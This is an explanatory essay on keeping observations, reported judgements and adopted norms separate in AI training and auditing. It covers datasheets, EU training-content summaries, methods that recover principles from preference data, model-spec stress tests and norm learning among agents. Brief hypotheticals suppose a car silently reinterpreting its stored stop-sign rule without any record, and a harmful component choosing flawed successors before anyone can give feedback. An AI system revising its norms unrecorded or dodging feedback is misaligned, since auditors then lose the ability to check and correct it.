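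Olson and Forbus's Inverted World experiment, based on the moral-conventional task, also changed an input to see which verdicts changed. Olson's 2022 proposal for such a test included false exceptions, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop", and let the system answer "uncertain" so that a lack of evidence would not count as permission. Such tests change what people call right, whereas the stop-sign test changes how often people do something, and a system could pass one kind and fail the other.

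Few outsiders could pay to retrain a large language model four times, and developers rarely let them try. Outsiders can instead put the records and the code into the prompt and change them there. This is much cheaper, but a model could keep the facts and rules in a prompt apart while its weights still mixed the two.

### Documents about training data

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that datasets come with datasheets, like those that describe how electronic components behave and what they are for. Each datasheet answers questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues tested the questions by writing datasheets for two existing datasets, revised them where they found gaps, and then gave them to product teams at two large technology companies.

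One question is whether the data were directly observable, reported by people, or inferred from other data. This is close to the distinction between behaviour and reported judgement, but the examples of directly observable data include film ratings, which record what viewers thought of a film. A developer could therefore classify moral ratings as directly observable too. An auditor would also want to know what question the raters thought they were answering, and whether the developer means to follow their answers or only to predict them.

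The datasheet includes a question about whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. For the traffic records, the answer could be "deciding what a car is allowed to do".

Datasheets are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment. Companies must disclose whether they trained a model on feedback from another AI, and must describe any human feedback they commissioned. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

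For human feedback, though, the template has only a yes-or-no box and a space for a description. It has no field for the instructions given to raters or for a written specification, and companies need not disclose how much of their data came from each source. A company could therefore complete the form without revealing whether its ratings recorded tastes, moral views or company policy. The Commission wrote the template largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, not for auditing norms.

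*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search for published summaries in January 2026, about half a year before enforcement was due to begin. The search found four summaries from other developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Some of those absences may have been lawful, since developers have until August 2027 to publish one for models released before August 2025.

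Blankvoort and colleagues graded these five documents on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored 93 per cent for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33 per cent. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the document to meet the legal requirement. Their points follow the template's fields, so even a perfect score would presumably not show what role each input played.

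### Recovering principles from preference data

Where the documents are missing or vague, an auditor can work backwards from the raters' choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Anthropic's Constitutional AI. They start with the choices and look for principles that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the rater chose, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
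2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the program compares the results with the raters' choices.
4. The program keeps the principles that match the choices best.

One check is to give a language model only the final list and have it predict choices that were not used to write the list. Findeis and colleagues made this hard by reversing every choice in a set of human preferences, so that the worse answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices without a list, and with 66 per cent when it was given a list that the method had extracted from other reversed choices.

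This success also shows why a recovered principle cannot justify anything by itself. In a smaller test, Findeis and colleagues built a dataset that rewarded false, useless and rude answers, and the method often recovered rules close to the ones used to build it. Those rules described the data correctly but were not a reason to build a chatbot that followed them. Similarly, if a company uses the method and finds that its raters favour flattery, it still needs a bridge premise to conclude that its model should flatter people.

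A recovered principle may not be the one that raters used, because several lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well, just as several combinations of planner and reward fitted the same driver. In two of the datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined, a principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched about 57 per cent of the choices to which it applied. Raters may have wanted detail, which tends to make answers longer, and probably did not mean to reward padding.

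*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyses people's choices without asking a language model to guess at reasons. The method turns each of the two answers in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a signal into a few recurring parts, describes each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model puts the features into words, such as "uses emojis", and a statistical model estimates how much each one affects an answer's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

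The preferences that a dataset can measure are distinct from those that raters express. If both answers in every pair are equally honest, the raters' choices provide no evidence about whether they value honesty, however many pairs they rate. An auditor can find such gaps before anyone rates the pairs.

A study of seven datasets found conflicting preferences. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In a dataset collected by Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that raters favoured polite answers in two collections, but voters in a public arena barely did.

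Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena examples where this feature was strongest, mostly cases in which voters had preferred unsafe content to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9 per cent of safety tests, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. After the reversal it reached 46.2 per cent, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The improvement came from the researchers' adopted norm that a model should refuse such requests. The reversal also left 1,000 entries that no longer recorded the actual votes. Gebru and colleagues' datasheet includes a question about whether the creators kept the raw data, which an auditor would need here to tell the voters' opinions from the researchers' corrections.

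### Why labelling the data is not enough

Suppose that a developer labels every training example correctly as an observation, a judgement or a norm. The label is a fact about the example, and it does not determine which weights the example changes. A toy network shows what can go wrong. It contains one internal number, *h*, which rises as rolling comes to look normal, and it uses *h* for both of its answers:

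log-odds that the next driver rolls = 2*h*

log-odds that rolling is allowed = *h* − 2

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so log-odds of zero mean 50 per cent. When 10 per cent of drivers roll, training sets *h* to about −1.1. The network then gives a 10 per cent probability that the next driver rolls, and a 4 per cent probability that rolling is allowed. If the developer replaces the records with ones in which 90 per cent roll, all labelled as observations, *h* rises to about 1.1. The forecast correctly rises to 90 per cent, but the probability that rolling is allowed also rises, from 4 to 29 per cent, even though none of the new records is about what is allowed.

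An auditor has to record the probabilities to detect this, because the network's more likely verdict is "must stop" both times. The labels alone would not make a network keep the two answers separate. A real network has billions of weights and could learn to do so, especially from many examples of acts that are common but forbidden.

Real preference data carry a similar risk. In one dataset, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The raters did not seem hostile to the environment, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Even if the data were accurately labelled as "raters' preferences", a reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in conversations where it matters.

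### Testing models against a written specification

An outsider who cannot see the training data can still compare a model's answers with the standard that its developer has published. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to face a company's board asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

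Zhang and colleagues had twelve models answer the requests and another model score, from 0 to 6, how far each answer favoured each value. They used the spread of the scores to find requests on which the models disagreed. They then tested answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, with three models from different companies as judges. All five models failed on 1.1 per cent of requests in a random sample, and on 9.7 per cent of the requests where they disagreed most with one another.

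Zhang and colleagues take these joint failures as a sign that the document is faulty. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. They support this with cases in which principles contradict each other or can be read in more than one way. But the five models come from one company and probably share much of their training data, so habits learned from raters could also make them fail together.

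The results depend heavily on the judges. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.42. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of the most disputed requests that all five models fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges read the same wording differently, so the specification's writers can at least use it to find what to clarify.

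A model that passes such a test behaves as the document requires, but perhaps for another reason. It may refuse to promise the board a saving because the Model Spec requires honesty, or because raters happened to dislike overconfident answers. To find out, the developer would have to change the passage about honesty, retrain the model with the same ratings, and see whether the answer changed.

### What an auditor can trace

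How much of this an auditor can do depends on how the system stores its norms.

| | Rule-based supervisor | Norm frames with axioms | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the norm is | A line in a list of rules | An axiom or an evaluation slot | In the weights, mixed with the effects of other training |
| What an auditor can trace a verdict to | The rule and the facts that triggered it | The axiom and the facts linked to it, or people's testimony | Features that tend to accompany the verdict |
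| How to change one input | Edit a rule or a fact | Edit an axiom, or add statements about one slot | Retrain the network, or change the prompt |

An auditor can read the supervisor's whole argument: a car must halt at a stop sign, there is a stop sign here, and no police officer is waving the car on. Norm frames let her see whether a verdict rests on an axiom or on what people told the program, but not whether those people approved of an act only because it was common.

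For neural networks, the tools allow only a partial check. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose internal features a researcher can inspect. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and it tends to be active in answers that people prefer. An auditor could infer that ethical language probably counts in an answer's favour, but not whether the preference began as a rater's taste, a moral view or a line in the company's guidelines. The descriptions are also incomplete, since the features that Movva and colleagues extracted accounted for only about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing.

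Most real systems would combine these types. A car with a written rule about stop signs still needs a neural network to recognise the sign, so when the auditor traces a decision back, she ends at the network's output about what the camera recorded. She can check that output against the footage without settling what the car ought to do.

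## When does the separation break down?

An "ought" seems to come straight from what people do when the question is which side of the road to use. A car should keep to whichever side others use, like the robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right. If an auditor swapped one set of traffic records for another and the car's verdict on what it should do changed, the auditor would normally suspect the developer of mixing facts with norms, but a verdict about which side to use ought to change with the records.

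### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis analysed such cases in *Convention* (1969). Suppose drivers care only about avoiding head-on collisions, and a share *p* of oncoming cars keep right. A driver who keeps right passes safely with probability *p*, and one who keeps left with probability 1 − *p*. She should therefore keep right whenever *p* is above one half, and doing so gives the next driver a reason to keep right too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes such arrangements as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone.

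When a car chooses which side of the road to drive on, past behaviour matters only as evidence of what other drivers will do next. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. A car that had learned from the previous week's records would have driven into oncoming traffic, even though the records were accurate.

Other norms depend on opinion as well as behaviour. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow on certain conditions. According to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these preferences depend on empirical expectations, which are about what other people do, and normative expectations, which are about what other people think one ought to do.

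| Kind of rule | Example | When a driver wants to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Keep to the right | If she expects others to keep right |
| Social norm | Take turns at a four-way stop | If she expects others to take turns and to think that she should |
| Moral rule | Do not run over pedestrians | Whatever others do or think |

At a four-way stop, each driver could save time by pushing in, but they all do better if they take turns. Bicchieri thinks a social norm turns this conflict into a coordination problem, though only for people who expect enough others to comply. A driver who loses that expectation will start pushing in too.

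According to *Social Norms*, people's behaviour agrees with their normative beliefs only when they have a conditional preference to conform and believe that others will conform. Some of the 600 or more drivers who rolled through the invented stop sign but said that drivers should stop might therefore stop if they thought everyone else would. Neither the traffic count nor the interviews recorded whether a driver's choice depended on what the driver expected others to do.

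Designers can accommodate conventions with a fixed principle, such as "drive on whichever side makes a collision least likely". The principle is the bridge premise, and the traffic records supply *p*. If the records change, the same principle gives a different verdict, just as local custom affected when Kim and colleagues' car could push into traffic. An auditor would accept the new verdict as long as the developer had listed this change as allowed.

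A system that learns from human behaviour needs a narrower principle than "do what most people do", because many norms are inefficient or even widely unpopular. Drivers might roll through a stop sign because each expects the driver behind to honk, even though hardly anyone would. A self-driving car designed to follow the norm would roll through too and strengthen the false expectation.

A large fleet of self-driving cars can also change the behaviour that its designers measured. Suppose people go on taking turns only while at least 70 per cent of cars do so, and the share among human drivers has fallen to 60 per cent. A company's cars make up a third of the traffic. If they copy human drivers, the overall share stays at 60 per cent and the custom collapses, but if they always take turns, the share rises to about 73 per cent and the custom survives. Because the designers' choice affects whether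 the custom survives, they cannot treat it as a fixed fact and have to decide whether it is worth keeping.

### Words that describe and judge at once

A moderator who calls a post cruel both describes the post and condemns it. In *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2016), Väyrynen contrasts "thin" evaluative words, such as "good" and "wrong", with "thick" ones, such as "kind", "tactful" and "cruel". Applying a thick word involves both evaluation and substantial description. The terms come from the philosopher Bernard Williams, although R. M. Hare had drawn a similar contrast in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

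Thick words would be no trouble if designers could split each one into a description and a verdict. "Cruel" might mean "deliberately causes suffering, and is wrong for that reason". John McDowell argued against such splitting, and Hilary Putnam later used thick concepts to attack the sharp division between facts and values. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If "cruel" were a description with disapproval attached, someone who did not share the disapproval could learn the description by itself.
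2. That person could then apply the word to new cases as well as anyone else.
3. But cruel acts may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise, apart from being what people with a certain concern would condemn.
4. If so, there is no separate description to learn.

A dentist causes pain without being cruel, and a child who leaves one classmate out of every game may be cruel without touching anyone. The third step is still open to doubt, because an outsider might learn the pattern from enough examples. A classifier trained on 10,000 posts that moderators had labelled "cruel" or "not cruel" might well predict their verdicts on new posts, but this would not show that anyone had found a neutral description, because the labels would come from people who share the concern.

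Balagopalan and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their labelling experiments. They call normative judgement a holistic process that people cannot neatly divide into finding facts and applying a rule. They give the example of a ban on dehumanising speech, where there is often no agreed truth about which posts qualify. However, their experiments are only indirect evidence about thick concepts, because they chose fairly plain features, such as a dog's size, and kept "sexually provocative" out of the dress code. They found a gap even with these features, but the experiments do not show whether it would be wider for a word like "dehumanising".

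A platform that bans dehumanising posts can still keep descriptive inputs separate from norms if it classifies them by their role rather than their wording. Moderators' verdicts are reported judgements, while the ban is an adopted norm, which should specify whose verdicts count. The platform could also replace the thick word "dehumanising" with something easier to check, such as "compares members of a religious group to vermin". It could then trace each removal to a fairly plain fact, but the new rule might miss, say, 40 of every 100 posts that moderators consider dehumanising.

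Removing every thick word would probably be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* cites Rosalind Hursthouse's claim that even toddlers can know how to follow "Be kind to your brother". Few toddlers could follow a list of the acts that count as kind. But a platform should not file "dehumanising" under facts and then claim that its software makes no value judgements. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that splitting judgement in this way can create "a false promise of objectivity".

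### When someone acts better than their principles

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up in rural Missouri, where people treated slaves as property, and his conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says the man is white. He then blames himself for being too weak to do right.

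Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's decision to protect Jim as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. Every reason Huck can think of favours turning Jim in, and he has only his feelings against it. A machine that acted strictly on the norms of Huck's society would have reported Jim.

A machine that imitated most people in that society would presumably have reported Jim too. The story therefore supports learning from Huck, but not from common behaviour. Even learning from Huck would be difficult, because inverse reinforcement learning could conclude either that he wants Jim to be free or that he wants to report Jim but lacks the nerve. A program that discarded every choice people regard as a mistake would also discard Huck's correct decision not to report Jim.

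Bennett's opposite case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had carried out mass murder and still "remained decent fellows". Bennett thinks Himmler felt sympathy but overrode it on principle, and that this harmed his health. The theologian Jonathan Edwards approved of eternal torment and apparently had little sympathy to override. He expected the saints in heaven to rejoice at the sight of the damned.

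Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever is easiest at the time. Bennett thinks this will turn out well for someone as kind as Huck, but he does not recommend it, because principles protect people from acting badly when they are angry, mean or depressed. He would rather keep principles and check them against feelings. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when his experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into almost a pacifist. Bennett does not think feelings should always win, however. He believes it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, even though some incidents were ghastly enough to make a participant doubt it.

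Other philosophers have argued about whether Huck deserves any credit. James Montmarquet denies it because Huck did not believe he ought to help Jim, and *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against him. A designer can leave that question open, because the design depends on whether acts like Huck's are evidence that a norm is wrong.

Keeping behaviour and norms separate makes such evidence easier to find. If one person in 1,000 shelters a runaway, a program that averages everyone's behaviour will treat that person as noise. A system that stores the two separately could list cases where people broke a norm at some risk to themselves, and pass the list to whoever has the authority to change the norm. The list would also include people who took risks to harm others, so someone would have to judge each case. Separation does not help if everyone who can revise a norm shares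 the mistake behind it. In Huck's Missouri, the authorities might have responded to the list by hiring more slave-hunters.

### Learning norms from how a community enforces them

Many norms are unwritten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules, which typically appear as common behaviour maintained by sanctions and social pressure. A newcomer to an office may have to work out from a few cold looks that people shouldn't eat fish at their desks. Behaviour is the only source for such norms, so the newcomer must distinguish what people require from what they just happen to do.

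*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The researchers placed a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, in a debating group with two GPT-5-nano agents. The group discussed difficult multiple-choice questions, each over three rounds. It also had a hidden norm, drawn from a list of 48, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" in place of "therefore". The researchers chose arbitrary norms so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training.

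The other agents shared their reasoning if the newcomer's latest message followed the norm, and otherwise replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often later. Learning the norm helped it because seeing the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions got fewer than 30 per cent of the questions right, because it rarely worked out the norm. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, which rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

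- Direct Edit makes the message resemble the other agents' messages.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the norm and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the group accepted with messages that it refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents believes about the norm.

Direct Edit did best on average and followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. The average was 69 per cent when the module used Gemma 4 31B, but only about 35 per cent when it used GPT-5 Nano. Success depended heavily on the form of the norm. Modules followed rules about small insertions, such as a symbol, 61 per cent of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17 per cent. One combination of module and model learned to open messages with the invented word "gramblix" in 62 per cent of cases, but with "zorbax" in under 2 per cent.

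The researchers next gave individual agents habits that the group did not enforce. In one run the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this norm, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In general, the better a module followed the true norm, the more of these habits it copied. Modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

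Direct Edit's copying is unsurprising, since its prompt asked it to make the message consistent with "the communication patterns observed" and did not mention norms or refusals. The Contrastive results are better evidence, because that module's prompt defined a norm as behaviour whose absence leads to exclusion and asked for the minimal rule.

In a final experiment, the other agents' habits took many words, such as opening answers with a sonnet, while the newcomer was limited to 200 words. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply across nearly all the designs, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback. They infer from the fall that the models kept copying, which is plausible, though long and irrelevant material in the transcripts might also have distracted the modules from the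 norm.

The newcomer's problem has a solution in principle. Suppose it has noticed three things that other agents do. It could leave out one at a time:

| The newcomer's message contains | Reply |
|---|---|
| Lightning bolt, star and "side" | Shared reasoning |
| Star and "side" | No response |
| Lightning bolt and "side" | Shared reasoning |
| Lightning bolt and star | Shared reasoning |

Only the lightning bolt emoji affects whether the group refuses a message. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should test for this by checking whether the group would have refused a message without a given behaviour. In their experiments, the newcomer took part on a preset schedule, and they leave building modules that choose when to observe and when to participate to later work. Among people, each test would mean deliberately risking an offence, which is tolerable for emojis but not for anything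 serious.

Even a perfect result would only describe what the group enforces. The citizens of Huck's Missouri enforced the return of runaway slaves, and a newcomer with excellent normative competence would have learned that rule quickly. Designers who want a machine to comply with what it learns still need a bridge premise, perhaps "follow local conventions that harm nobody", which covers the lightning bolt but excludes returning runaway slaves.

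### When no feedback is final

The designs discussed so far treat some input as the standard, whether a traffic code, a set of axioms or a written specification. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether any input should be treated that way. Adam Shimi and two fellow reviewers describe his aim as different from both value learning and imitation learning.

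His main example is language. Children encounter many mistakes, yet they learn to tell them from correct usage. They cannot do so by consulting the rules, since even linguists do not have a complete set. What people say, what grammar books prescribe and what speakers judge to be correct are all good evidence of correct English, but any of them can be wrong. People are also better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, so a learner could come to speak better than its teachers.

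Demski wants machines to learn what they should do in the same way. At the stop sign, a passenger might give three kinds of feedback:

1. "You should have stopped there."
2. "When I say 'careful' near a junction, I mean stop."
3. "Don't take my complaints so seriously when I'm late."

The first is about an action, the second about how to interpret feedback, and the third about how much weight to give it. Any of them could be mistaken, so Demski wants a system that can learn at every level and use new feedback to reinterpret old feedback. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up to the proposal, explains that learning at every level lets people correct a mistake wherever it occurs, so that nothing becomes permanent because of a design error.

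Demski sketched one way to build this, using a quantilizer, a program that optimises only mildly. It takes a set of mostly safe options, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction. If one plan in 1,000 would be catastrophic but has the highest estimated value, a program that always takes the top plan will choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 5 per cent will choose it one time in 50. In Demski's sketch, further quantilizers choose the value estimates, the set of safe options and the fraction, and the process repeats until another round would make no difference.

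He acknowledges two serious faults in the sketch. Designers must decide in advance how each piece of feedback changes the system, so the system cannot fully reinterpret what people tell it. A harmful component could also select harmless-looking successors with hidden flaws and be replaced before anyone gave feedback on it. It is also unclear whether people can give sensible feedback on something as abstract as how to learn from feedback.

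If Demski is right that an adopted norm is one more piece of fallible evidence, the reason for storing it separately is less clear. But a standard that is open to revision still applies until it is revised. Drivers must obey the current traffic code even though the legislature may amend it next year. An auditor needs a dated record of each change, with the reason and the person who approved it. The danger is that a system makes such changes without recording them. If a car concluded that "must stop" really meant "must be careful", it could roll through every stop sign while its stored norm still read "must stop".

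Spizzirri similarly objects only to closed specifications, which no longer change in response to what they govern. He imagines an assistant whose designers require it to get users' consent before any important action. At first, consent means explicit approval. Over time, users grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would never have accepted from a stranger. The assistant still complies with the written norm, but somebody now has to decide whether this approval counts as consent. Storing the norm separately preserves its wording but doesn't update it, so designers have to schedule the review themselves.

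### Who chooses the norms

People disagree about values, and some of the disagreement may be permanent. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. Engineers sometimes respond by keeping several scores instead of one. Suppose a platform is choosing between three moderation policies:

| Policy | Free expression | Safety |
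|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 |
| Strict | 2 | 9 |

None of the three policies beats another on both scores. With a weight of 0.7 on expression and 0.3 on safety, the light policy scores 6.9, against 6.0 and 4.1 for the others. Equal weights favour the moderate policy, and reversing the original weights favours the strict one. Spizzirri points out that the platform must eventually choose a policy, and that keeping two scores only postpones the weighing. He thinks there are no correct weights. Some weights could still be unreasonable, and a body that answers to the platform's users might have a better claim to set the weights than an engineer working alone.

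Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who reject it. He instead looks for a fair way to choose principles. One possibility, which he takes from John Rawls, is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. For example, one person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because these rights have tended to reduce suffering.

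Gabriel considers aligning AI with the principles of justice that each society accepts, but points out that governing a territory does not give someone the right to decide how people there use AI, and that a practice can be oppressive even with widespread support. Human rights might set limits that hold everywhere. Rights against violence have broad support but leave most decisions open, including whether to roll through an empty junction. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support.

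Existing codes of AI ethics suggest that the agreement may be thin. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review in which Jobin and colleagues examined 84 documents. They found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Private companies had produced the largest share, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

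One objection is that separating norms from data only moves the choice from the people who collect the data to the people who write the norms, and might even concentrate power. If 1,000 raters shape a model through their preferences, each has a small influence, whereas five employees could write its specification. This is a fair worry, but raters usually follow a company's instructions, and the company also decides whom to hire and what to ask. The company still has this influence when norms and data are mixed, and outsiders have more trouble seeing it.

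A written specification is easier to dispute than a million ratings, but disputing it doesn't guarantee any influence over it. If a chatbot's users complain about a passage, the company can still keep it.
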